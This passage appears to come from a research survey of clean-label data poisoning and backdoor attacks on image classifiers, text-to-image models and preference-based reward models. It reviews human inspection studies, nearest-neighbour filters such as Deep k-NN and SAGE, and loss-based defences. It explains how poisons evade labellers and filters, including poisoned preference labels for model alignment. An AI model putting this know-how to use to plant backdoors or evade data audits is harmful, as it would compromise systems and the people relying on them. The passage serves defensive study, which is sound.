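With a d′ of 0.25, a randomly chosen poison would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean picture only 57% of the time. Telling the labellers to be stricter would not have helped much, because to catch half of these poisons they would have had to flag about 40% of the clean pictures.

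Zeng and colleagues describe the result as close to random guessing, since someone who flags one picture in ten at random would miss 90% of the poisons. The labellers did slightly better than that, but the advantage is uncertain because only 15 people inspected those five sets, and their false alarm rate may have differed from the average for all 48.

### What the labellers were checking

The labellers seem to have relied mainly on the labels. They missed slightly more of the poisons that changed both the picture and the label than of those with only a wrong label, even though several attacks in the first group used visible triggers. If the labellers had also been searching the pictures for triggers, the visible ones should have made those poisons easier to spot. The first group also included WaNet and other attacks with faint triggers, so this comparison of averages is only suggestive.

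The question the labellers had to answer may have encouraged this, because it combined two claims researchers make for clean-label poisons, that the label is right and that the picture looks unaltered. A labeller who noticed grain in a correctly labelled frog could reasonably have taken it for a poor photograph and accepted it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such poisons survive a normal labelling check, but weaker evidence that nobody can see the changes.

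Three of the five attacks that changed only the picture were versions of Narcissus, so the average of 86% reflects that attack more than clean-label poisons in general. All the pictures came from CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of image resolution to future work.

### Why a few missed poisons matter

Many automatic defences need a small set of clean pictures to start from, often about 1,000. People are commonly used to select this set, but even the better inspection results may not be good enough for that. Zeng and colleagues tested how pure the set has to be.

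One of the methods they tried removes a backdoor by retraining the model using 1,000 traffic-sign pictures. It cut the attack success rate to 12.58% when all the pictures were clean, but the rate was 81.82% when eight of them were BadNets poisons. At the labellers' error rates, every 1,000 passed pictures would include about 13 poisons for attacks that changed both the picture and the label, and about 95 for attacks that changed only the picture.

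Someone building such a set can do without many of the clean pictures, so they could keep only pictures that three labellers all pass. If the labellers made mistakes independently, the 13 poisons per 1,000 would fall to about 0.2. The 95 would fall only to about 86, because each labeller passes almost as large a share of those poisons as of the clean pictures. The real gains would be smaller, since a picture that confuses one labeller is likely to confuse another.

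### Tests that attackers run on their own attacks

Researchers who propose an attack often add a user study to show that people can't see it. Participants in these studies usually answer a narrower question than the professional labellers did.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes a human inspection test of InvLBA, an attack on people who use an image generator to enlarge a small training set. InvLBA changes the generator's internal representation of a picture partway through generation, and the remaining steps help make the change less visible. The test follows the WaNet paper's protocol. Participants looked at groups of five pictures, one poisoned and four clean, and tried to pick the poisoned one. The fooling rate is the share of groups in which they picked wrongly. Random guessing would give an expected fooling rate of 80%.

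The researchers first briefed 20 participants on what backdoor triggers typically look like. They used 200 groups from each of three datasets. The fooling rate was 80.78% for CIFAR-10, 80.43% for a subset of ImageNet and 79.45% for photographs of cars.

If all 20 people judged all 200 groups, each rate comes from 4,000 judgements and has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, because judgements by the same person or about the same picture are correlated. Even so, the result is closer to guessing than the labellers' was. People with a d′ of 0.25 would pick the right picture about 26% of the time, which is a fooling rate of 74%.

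This tests whether a poisoned picture looks unaltered and does not involve its label. Using generated pictures may have helped the attack, since the paper notes that they have artefacts of their own, which make a trigger harder to identify. The same change might be easier to see in an ordinary photograph.

#### Poisons beside their originals

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, gave participants more help. Their attack targets vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The researchers explained the attack to 50 volunteers and checked that they had understood it. The volunteers then judged 80 poisoned pictures from four datasets, each beside its clean version.

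In the first test, the clean picture was always on the left and the poison on the right. Volunteers rated how alike the two looked, from 1 for "very different" to 5 for exactly the same. More than half of the poisons averaged above 4.9. An average that high requires more than nine in ten ratings to be 5, so most volunteers saw no difference in those pairs.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the pictures' positions and asked volunteers which one was malicious. For about half of the poisons, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, while guessing would give 50%. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because the volunteers had to give an answer that could be wrong. In a rating task, people who have just heard about an attack designed to be invisible may lean towards high scores.

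The changes were small on average. Gong and colleagues report a PSNR of about 41 to 42 dB for the single-class version of their attack, which is about what changing every value in a picture by 2/255 would give. The near-chance result therefore does not show that people would miss changes that used a full budget of 8/255 or 16/255.

#### Hidden logos

An alteration can also be large and still look natural. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data for text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Their program paints a small logo onto a suitable object in each picture, such as a backpack, matches it to the picture's style, and leaves the caption unchanged. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts adding the logo to the pictures it generates, even when nobody asks for a logo.

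The researchers asked people to imagine they were choosing training data, and warned them that someone had manipulated some of the pictures. Each person saw 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals. They viewed the pictures one at a time and either accepted each one or rejected it for a stated reason, such as manipulation, poor quality or a mismatch with the caption.

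Participants rarely rejected the poisons as manipulated. In a separate run, the researchers pasted logos of similar size at random positions, and people easily spotted those. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can examine images, answered the same questions. It rejected the poisons slightly more often than people did, but it could barely tell them from the originals, which it rejected almost as often. Newer models might do better.

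Jang and colleagues counted a rejection as a detection only when the stated reason was manipulation. Someone who found a logo odd and chose "bad quality" would have kept the picture out of the training set without adding to the detection rate. The researchers also favoured visually complex pictures and dropped those in which the logo repeatedly failed to blend in. A real attacker could make the same selection, but the result doesn't apply to pictures chosen at random.

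#### Poisoned preferences

Developers often improve text-to-image models by showing people two pictures for the same description and recording which they prefer. That preference is the label. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, BadReward, that gets honest annotators to supply the label the attacker wants.

The attacker alters a good picture by up to 8/255 so that its features resemble those of a picture with unwanted content, such as blood. This method, called feature collision, is also used in the Poison Frogs attack. The attacker then pairs the altered picture with a worse one. Annotators choose the altered picture because it looks better, and the model learns to favour the unwanted content.

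Duan and colleagues tested the two claims separately. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs of pictures. They preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of the pairs, so the attacker would usually get the intended label. Asked whether anything looked anomalous, they flagged one in 120 of the altered pictures (0.83%).

The preference rate is high partly because the attacker deliberately makes the other picture in each pair worse. The rate shows that the added noise didn't spoil the better picture, but people could have noticed some noise and still preferred that picture.

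The audit included no ordinary, unpoisoned pairs for comparison, which makes its result harder to interpret. A rough substitute is a second set of 120 pictures that showed the unwanted content openly and had no added noise. Annotators flagged none of these and one in the first set, so the audit can't show whether people noticed the noise. Duan and colleagues call the evidence limited.

Individual annotators flagged between 0.83% and 7.5% of the altered pictures, and the combined figure equals the lowest of these. The combined preference rate, however, is higher than any single annotator's. Majority voting would produce this pattern. It makes sense for preferences, but in an audit it discards every warning that only one person gives, and one annotator alone flagged nine altered pictures.

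### How the design of a test affects its result

The tests differ in several ways that could change how many poisons people find.

| Test | Claim it examines | Original shown | What participants knew | Pictures without added changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Correct label and unaltered look, in one question | No | They had to separate clean pictures from poisons | 90% |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* | Unaltered look | No | What triggers typically look like | 80% |
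| Gong and colleagues, second test | Unaltered look | Yes | How the attack works | 50% |
| Jang and colleagues | Unaltered look | No | Some pictures were manipulated | 50% |
| Duan and colleagues | Preference label and unaltered look, in separate tasks | No | In the audit, they had to mark anomalies | A separate set |

#### Seeing the original

Comparing an image with its original helps people most when the change looks natural. The poisons in the logo study have an average PSNR of 24.8 dB for one dataset and 21.2 dB for the other, the same as if noise had changed every pixel value by about 15/255 and 22/255, respectively. By this measure, they differ from their originals far more than Megatron's poisons do. People accepted them as clean because logos on backpacks are common, but almost anyone would find the logo with the original image beside it.

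Whether a test should show inspectors the original pictures depends on whether they would have them in practice. Most labellers have no originals, but in the scenario Jang and colleagues describe, the attacker alters some pictures in a high-quality dataset and uploads the result to a sharing site. If the original dataset is still public, a careful curator could compare the two versions, and a test without originals would underestimate what inspection can achieve.

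#### Knowing what to look for

Knowing what the change looks like helps more than a general warning. In another part of the logo study, the researchers showed people the logo and asked them to find it in pictures generated by poisoned models. People found it in 85% of the pictures in which an automatic detector had already located it. This task is only loosely comparable to inspecting poisoned training data, because the pictures were the models' output and not the poisons themselves.

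The briefing for the InvLBA test may have helped less than it seems. A person who has learned to look for typical triggers, such as patches, blended patterns and warped edges, might overlook a change that the image generator embedded in the picture's texture.

#### Image size and zoom

Inspectors have to enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures, and the method they use affects what they can see. Some software smooths the enlarged picture, which blurs noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Other software turns each pixel into a square block, which preserves the noise but makes even clean pictures look rough.

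Noise also has fewer places to stand out in a small picture. A patch of sky that covers thousands of pixels in a large photograph may cover only a few dozen in a thumbnail.

In the InvLBA test, the fooling rate was almost the same for small pictures as for larger ones. This is weak evidence about changes that people can partly see, because enlarging a picture doesn't affect the score if participants can't find the trigger at any size.

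### Why the labellers missed so much

The professional labellers had a d′ of 0.25, much lower than the 1.9 that Zhao and colleagues' participants achieved at a budget of 16/255. At least one of the attacks tested on the labellers had the same budget.

The labellers had a higher miss rate because they had trouble telling poisoned pictures from clean ones, not because they were more cautious. When poisons are rare, people might want stronger evidence before they flag a picture, which would raise the miss rate but also lead them to flag fewer clean pictures. The labellers flagged a larger share of clean pictures than Zhao and colleagues' participants did.

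Image size is a more likely cause. The people who spotted most of the altered birds at 8/255 were looking at much larger pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are already blurry before any alteration, and some of the objects in them are hard to recognise, which would also help explain why the labellers flagged 9% of the clean pictures.

The task also differed. In both surveys, people judged only whether someone had altered a picture, and each saw about 50 pictures. The bird survey began with examples of altered and clean pictures. Each labeller had to check 1,000 pictures and their labels. For most of the 16 attacks, the label was the best clue. Professional labellers check labels for a living, so they may have treated this task as label checking too.

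The pattern of the changes may also have mattered. Two of the three Narcissus versions confined the noise to a shape or made it smooth, and people may notice such changes less easily than grain over the whole picture. To measure each factor's effect, someone would have to vary the factors one at a time with the same poisons. Until then, the 86% miss rate applies to labellers who view small pictures and also have to check labels, and the higher detection rates apply to people looking for alterations in larger pictures.

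### Why a result near chance does not prove invisibility

A small test can miss a weak ability to spot poisons. Suppose people can tell poisons from clean pictures with a d′ of 0.25, and they see one of each side by side. They would correctly pick the poison 57% of the time. In a test with 100 independent judgements, the standard error is 5 points, so a score of 57% could not be reliably distinguished from guessing. About 400 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

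An average can also hide poisons that are easy to spot. In Megatron's second test, about half of the poisons had identification rates below 48%, but nine people in ten could have identified a few of the others without changing that median. Those few could be enough to expose an attack, because a curator who finds one clear case has reason to examine everything from the same source. Averaging over people can similarly hide a sharp-eyed inspector, who may be more useful than a panel.

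It also matters whether the participants could have found anything at all. The logo study checks this by including crudely pasted logos, which people did spot. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the wrong labels serve the same purpose. The labellers caught over 90% of them, so they were clearly paying attention, which makes their failure to catch the other poisons more informative. The InvLBA paper gives a fooling rate only for its own attack, so readers can't tell how the same 20 people would have done with a trigger known to be visible.

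Nearly all of these tests involve judging one picture or one small group at a time, but an attack usually needs many poisons that share a feature, such as the faint aeroplane in the poison frogs. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could detect the repeated logo when they showed it several poisoned pictures together and asked about the whole set. Once it had found the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in the ones that followed.

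## Nearest-neighbour checks in feature space

A frog picture altered by feature collision still looks like a frog, so people accept the label "frog". In feature space, though, the picture lies among aeroplanes. A nearest-neighbour check can therefore expose it, because the training pictures with the most similar features are mostly aeroplanes.

Convex polytope poisons have a milder form of the same weakness. Each poison can keep some distance from the target, but the attacker still has to move ship images away from their own class to surround a frog image in feature space.

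In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to design a test that a curator can run before training. The team included Huang and Zhu, who had also worked on the attacks.

### How Deep k-NN works

The name is short for "deep k-nearest neighbours", where k is the number of neighbours that the check consults. It has five steps:

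1. Pass every training picture through a network and record its feature vector from the layer before the output.
2. For each picture, find the k pictures whose vectors are closest in straight-line distance.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Keep the picture if its own label is the most common one or ties for most common. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Train the final model on the pictures that remain.

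The check needs a network whose features separate the classes and a dataset in which most labels are correct. It doesn't require verified clean pictures or known poisons.

Poisons from one attack tend to lie near one another, so k must be large enough that the other neighbours outnumber them. Suppose five poisoned ships surround a target frog, with plenty of clean frogs nearby. Each poison has at most four other poisons among its neighbours. With k = 3, all three neighbours could be poisons, and the check would keep the picture. With k = 8, there could be four ships and four frogs, and a tie also keeps the picture. With k = 9, at least five of the neighbours are frogs, so the check discards the poison.

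In general, if there are p poisons, at most p − 1 of a poison's neighbours are also poisons. The other neighbours outnumber them when

k − (p − 1) > p − 1, which means k > 2p − 2

If a picture also counts as its own nearest neighbour, the poisons gain one vote and the condition becomes k > 2p. Peri and colleagues' rule that k should exceed twice the number of poisons is sufficient in both cases.

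The rule relies on the clean neighbours all having the same label. With k = 11, "ship" could still be the most common label if the neighbours were five ships, three frogs and three deer. Peri and colleagues rarely saw this, because a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes.

A curator doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues suggest setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values remove too many clean pictures. In a class of 50 frogs, a clean picture has only 49 other pictures that share its label, so if k is well over 100, a neighbouring class can outnumber them in the vote. Test accuracy fell slightly once k passed twice the class size and sharply once it passed four times.

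The vote also becomes less reliable if the target's class is small. When the researchers cut the frog class to less than 70% of the size of the other classes, the check stopped fewer attacks. When they copied the frog pictures until the class was back to full size, each picture counted several times in the vote, which made the check almost perfect again.

### Two early successes

Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisons for the feature-collision test. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, used its features to filter the clean pictures and poisons together, and then fine-tuned the network on what was left.

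The researchers compared Deep k-NN with two older kinds of outlier check. One averages the feature vectors in each class to find its centre, then removes a fixed share of the pictures, starting with those farthest from the centre. The other, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of each class and flags the pictures outside it. As a control, the researchers also removed pictures at random. "Attacks stopped" is the share of otherwise successful attacks that failed after the check.

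| Check, against feature collision | Poisons removed | Clean pictures removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 74.5% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 74.5% |

Deep k-NN missed only one poison. It also discarded 0.6% of the clean pictures, about 300 in a training set of 50,000, or roughly six for every poison. Accuracy did not visibly drop.

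The class-centre check did better than its 395 suggests. Its 1% quota let it remove only about 50 pictures from a class of 5,000. That was also the number of poisons in each set, so it could catch them all only if it removed nothing else from that class. On average, about 25 of the 50 pictures it removed from the class were poisons, so it did rank poisons as highly unusual.

The convex polytope test used less data. The researchers trained networks on 48,000 clean pictures and fine-tuned them on 500 others, 50 from each class. They made 102 sets of five poisons and tested them on eight network architectures, two of which the attacker had not used to make the poisons. This time, they also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered pictures so that small alterations affect its features less, but doesn't filter anything out.

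| Defence, against convex polytope | Poisons removed | Clean pictures removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Distance from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | none | none | 98.6% | 85.2% |

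Here the simple class-centre check was almost as good as Deep k-NN, but its quota happened to suit the attack. The figures fit a quota of 10%, or five pictures per class, and the poisoned class contained exactly five poisons, which the check nearly always removed. It also had to remove five clean pictures from each of the other nine classes, which is 45 of the 495 clean pictures, or 9.1%.

The one-class SVM stopped no more attacks than random removal did. Random removal stopped a third of the attacks even though it removed only 9% of the poisons, which means many of these attacks were fragile.

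Deep k-NN discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures in this test, compared with 0.6% in the first. A likely reason is that the network had not been trained on the 500 fine-tuning pictures. In the first test, it had already been trained on the clean pictures being checked, and networks usually separate the classes more clearly for pictures they have trained on.

Both tests favoured the defender because the features came from a network trained only on clean data, the victim only fine-tuned that network, and neither attack was designed to evade the check. Peri and colleagues warn that the check may work less well against poisons that don't cluster near the target's class.

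### More poisons and unfamiliar targets

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) tested the check on a stronger variant of the convex polytope attack. This attack makes the average of the poisons' feature vectors match the target's, so the individual poisons don't have to match it. If a flat boundary puts the target on the frog side, at least one poison must be on that side too, but the others can stay closer to the ships.

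The tests used the same fine-tuning set-up, with 50 targets, eight victim networks and a pixel budget of 25.5/255. The table gives the average number of Bullseye Polytope poisons that Deep k-NN removed.

| k | Removed, of 5 poisons | Attack success | Removed, of 10 poisons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.25% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24.75% | 2.7 | 51.75% |
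| 8 | 4.8 | 1.25% | 5.7 | 31.25% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 9.5 if 10 were present; 5.0 here | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.25% |

The results fit the rule closely. The threshold 2p − 2 is 8 for five poisons and 18 for ten, and at those values of k the check removed about 95% of the poisons. It did slightly worse with k = 2 than with k = 1, because an even number of neighbours allows ties, and a tie keeps the picture. At k = 10 with five poisons, it also removed about 21 clean pictures, or 4.3%, the same share as in Peri and colleagues' work.

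Extra poisons weakened the class-centre check far more. With ten poisons and a quota of five removals per class, the check removed five poisons from the poisoned class, but the other five remained and the attack still succeeded 37.5% of the time. With 25 poisons, half of the ship pictures were poisoned, and removing 40% of the whole dataset lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%. The poisons had shifted the class centre towards themselves, and each clean picture removed gave the remaining poisons more influence.

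Deep k-NN missed most of the poisons when they outnumbered the clean pictures in the target's class, because there were too few clean pictures nearby to outvote them.

The check also worked less well when the target belonged to none of the classes. An intruder not enrolled in a face-recognition system would be such a target. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets for a network that sorts pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A flower's clean neighbours come from several classes, so they split their votes, and the poisons' label can win without a majority. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 of the 500 pictures, 45 of them clean.

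### Training from scratch

A victim who trains a new network on the poisoned data may have no clean network from which to extract features. After all of a network's layers have been trained on the poisoned frog images, those images again lie among the other frogs in its feature space, so a nearest-neighbour check has little to detect.

The attack usually fails in that case too. In their original paper on gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from scratch on poisons made with different objectives. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and Bullseye 3.75%, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Feature collision and Bullseye succeeded much more often on a six-layer network with a pixel budget of 32/255, at 52.5% and 78.75% respectively.

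Gradient-matching poisons are harder for the check to catch because they don't need to be near the target. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) plots the features of a poisoned network. The Bullseye poisons lay on top of the target, but the gradient-matching poisons gathered on the opposite side of the boundary and shifted it until the target fell on their side. A poison in that position can have neighbours with its own label, in which case the vote doesn't flag it.

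The original gradient-matching paper also tested an outlier filter on the victim's features. In a class of 5,000 pictures that included 2,000 poisons, removing the most unusual 10% took out 248 poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random removal. This was a hard case for any outlier filter, since poisons that make up 40% of a class can't all be unusual within it.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) ran Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 500 of which were gradient-matching poisons. It removed 31 of the poisons and 464 clean images. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about a sixth as many poisons, but Deep k-NN still missed 94% of them.

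Oddly, the attack succeeded in only 3% of trials after this filtering, down from 65% without it. Test accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 86.3%. Removing 1% of the training pictures would not normally lower accuracy by six points, so the two models probably differed in some other way. The number of poisons removed is therefore better evidence of what the check can find than the fall in attack success.

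Pictures with a visible trigger patch can also pass the check, because a correctly labelled ship with a patch stamped on it still has the features of a ship, and its nearest neighbours can still be other ships. In the 2021 comparison, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data with two kinds of patch. Using Deep k-NN changed the attack success rate from 70% to 73% for one patch and from 80% to 77% for the other, both within the margin of error.

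### The 2026 comparison

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares Deep k-NN and six other filters with its new method. It tests them against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching at pixel budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255. Each CIFAR-10 attack used 500 poisons, and the researchers repeated it with 20 different poisoned datasets. They set k to the class size, 5,000 for CIFAR-10, which is well above twice the number of poisons.

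Deep k-NN nevertheless found few of them. Depending on the pixel budget, it removed on average 34 to 115 of the 500 feature-collision poisons, 65 to 219 of the Bullseye poisons and 19 to 56 of the gradient-matching poisons. The feature-collision result is far below the 799 out of 800 in the original test.

Results for Bullseye Polytope vary just as widely between papers.

| Test | Poisons | Pixel budget | k | Result of Deep k-NN |
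|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 10 in 500 pictures | 25.5/255 | 22 | Removed 99% of poisons |
| Hong and colleagues | 500 in 50,000 | 16/255 | 500 | Removed 86%; attack success 25% |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2021 | 500 in 50,000 | 16/255 | Set from the known number of poisons | Attack success 75% |
| Han and colleagues | 500 in 50,000 | 8/255 to 22/255 | 5,000 | Removed 13% to 44% |

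The choice of k may partly explain this. Hong and colleagues used k = 500 and described it as the best setting from the original study, but that study used 5,000 for a training set of this size. With 500 poisons, k should be above 1,000 under the rule. However, a small k can't explain the low rates that Han and colleagues found, because they used a much larger k.

A larger pixel budget also makes poisons easier to find, because it lets the attacker move them farther from their own class. In Han and colleagues' tests, Deep k-NN removed more than three times as many Bullseye poisons at a budget of 22/255 as at 8/255. The original feature-collision poisons had no fixed budget and contained a faint copy of the target, so they were probably unusually easy to detect.

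Features from a poisoned network are a less likely cause. Han and colleagues don't say which network supplied the features, but the average number of clean pictures Deep k-NN removed stayed between 186 and 188 in all nine CIFAR-10 settings, which suggests that the features came from the same network each time.

#### Starting from known poisons

SAGE also compares pictures in feature space, but it asks whether a picture resembles known poisons, not whether its label matches its neighbours'. The defender first verifies 22 pictures from the poisoned dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A separate network, trained on a collection with 100 other classes, supplies the features. Each remaining picture i then receives the score

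gᵢ = Σ exp(τsᵢⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the verified pictures j. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, vⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes a picture if its score is at least 0.5. There are ten times as many verified clean pictures as verified poisons, so a picture is removed only if each poison gets, on average, at least ten times the weight of a clean picture.

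The table shows the average results at 16/255. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), drops pictures whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

| Attack | Deep k-NN: poisons found / clean lost | SAGE | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 85 / 188 | 497 / 272 | 454 / 8,736 | 42 / 958 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 176 / 188 | 496 / 336 | 481 / 8,756 | 84 / 916 |
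| Gradient matching | 39 / 186 | 480 / 417 | 60 / 20,115 | 51 / 949 |

Across all nine CIFAR-10 settings, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and discarded 272 to 506 clean pictures, or about 0.5% to 1% of the training set. No attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials afterwards. Gradient-matching poisons evidently resemble one another closely enough for SAGE to find most of the rest from just two of them, even though they may not sit among the target's class.

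SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons and wrongly removed 61 clean pictures, while Deep k-NN found 78 poisons and wrongly removed 143 clean pictures. The attack succeeded in six of 20 trials without a defence, four with Deep k-NN and two with SAGE, but 20 trials are too few to rank the two methods by attack success.

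Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, but did not run Deep k-NN on them. The four were Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which chooses which pictures to poison so that the trigger has more effect. SAGE reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, and those of the Wicked Oddities versions from 90–94% to 27–46%. Activation clustering and SPECTRE, which check the statistics of each class's features, did better than SAGE against Narcissus but worse against all three versions of Wicked Oddities. A filter called FLARE reduced the success rates of those three the most, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to about 50%.

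SAGE has an advantage over Deep k-NN in this comparison because it starts with two confirmed poisons from the attack it is meant to detect. When 1% of the pictures are poisons, a random sample of 200 contains two on average, but someone still has to recognise them. At the error rates of the professional labellers who inspected CIFAR-10 pictures, people would have to inspect about 1,400 pictures to find two poisons, and they would also flag about 130 clean ones.

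Han and colleagues assume that a forensic expert can verify the clean pictures without mistakes, and they did not test what happens if a poison ends up among them. In a separate test, drawing the verified pictures at random instead of taking two from each class raised the number of clean pictures lost from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. The researchers also did not test attackers who know about SAGE. They expect that poisons that resemble one another less would be harder for SAGE to find, though each might also contribute less to the attack.

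## Loss, influence and gradient checks

A gradient-matching poison can lie among pictures with its own label, so a nearest-neighbour vote may not flag it. But any poison that works must change the model during training. Some checks therefore examine how fast each example's loss falls, how strongly the example affects the model, or how its gradient compares with those of other examples.

### Examples that a model learns too quickly

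Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks. They tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures over the first epochs (passes through the training data). The loss on the poisoned pictures fell much faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

Dogs vary in breed, pose and background, so a network needs many epochs to learn what they have in common. A trigger usually looks much the same in every poison and always comes with the same label, so the network learns it faster. The researchers also found that the loss fell faster for stronger attacks. They consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that was hard to learn would need more poisons.

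Simply deleting low-loss pictures does not work well. Some individual poisons keep a high loss even when the average is low, and after about 20 epochs many clean pictures have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore keeps the two groups apart:

1. Train for 20 epochs with a floor γ = 0.5 under the loss. Training lowers a picture's loss as usual while it is above the floor, but raises it when it drops below. In symbols, the network minimises sign(L − γ) × L. Clean pictures stay near the floor, while poisons tend to fall through it.
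2. Isolate the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.
3. Train for 60 more epochs on all the data to recover accuracy.
4. In the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the isolated pictures while lowering it on the others, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

Li and colleagues tested the isolation step on BadNets, with 10% of the pictures poisoned. Without the floor, 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. With the floor, 100% were. The floor also raised the share from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet and from 89% to 100% on traffic signs.

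Despite these figures, the method left at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisons in the data, because it isolated only 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. When the researchers discarded the isolated pictures and trained a new network on the rest, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The unlearning step reduced the success rate to 3%.

### What a correct label changes

Learning a trigger does less to lower a network's loss when the label is already correct. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a clean-label backdoor, describes the trigger in mislabelled pictures as a shortcut. Kirci and Gursoy's *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that researchers generally consider clean-label attacks harder because the content already fits the label. The loss on a patched frog labelled "frog" may therefore fall about as fast as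 the loss on any other frog.

Some clean-label poisons should start with a high loss. In the label-consistent backdoor, the attacker deliberately makes the poisoned pictures hard to recognise. A feature-collision poison has the features of another class, so a network in which only the last layer is trained will tend to misclassify it at first. Feature collision and gradient matching also have no trigger that the network could learn early.

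The 2021 results only partly fit this reasoning. The label-consistent backdoor was among the six attacks whose loss was almost zero after two epochs. Loss fell more slowly for feature collision and for SIG, a backdoor that adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning still cut attack success from 99.8% to 0% for the label-consistent backdoor, from 99.5% to 0.1% for SIG, and from 88.5% to 0.1% for feature collision.

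The poisoning rate probably made these clean-label backdoors unusually easy to spot. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, the size of a whole class. If all the poisons came from the chosen class, every picture in it had the trigger, and the trigger alone predicted the label perfectly. Li and colleagues also tested a rate of 1%, or a tenth of the class. The defence still reduced attack success to almost zero, from 54% for the label-consistent backdoor and 62% for SIG. They did not test nearly as few poisons as the 25 that are enough for Narcissus.

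### Loss checks in 2025 and 2026

The loss signal can also disappear when the labels are wrong. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a user trains only a small classifier on top of a ready-made network. They ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on traffic signs poisoned with BadNets and with Blended, a backdoor that mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. Both attacks change labels. The method isolated 392 pictures, none of them poisoned. When the researchers raised the isolation rate to 5%, it isolated 1,960 pictures, and again none were poisoned.

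The ready-made features made clean pictures easy to learn. The classifier learned them about as fast as BadNets poisons and faster than Blended poisons. The defence then unlearned clean data, and at the 1% isolation rate accuracy fell from about 78% to 47%.

In confusion training, a newer way to use loss, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and some trusted clean pictures that have random wrong labels. The wrong labels prevent the network from learning what dogs and frogs look like, but do not interfere much with learning a trigger. Pictures that the network still fits well are therefore suspicious.

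Han and colleagues tested confusion training on clean-label attacks in 2026. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 10%, although accuracy also fell from 95% to 91%. It was much less effective against the three versions of Wicked Oddities, which still succeeded 57% to 81% of the time. Bullseye Polytope, which has no trigger, succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials before the check and in 25% to 70% after it, depending on the pixel budget. A trigger that strongly indicates the class, as the Narcissus trigger does, seems to leave a usable loss signal even when the labels are correct.

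### Self-influence and isolated gradients

Self-influence measures how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that same example. If g is the example's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, its size is

gᵀ H⁻¹ g

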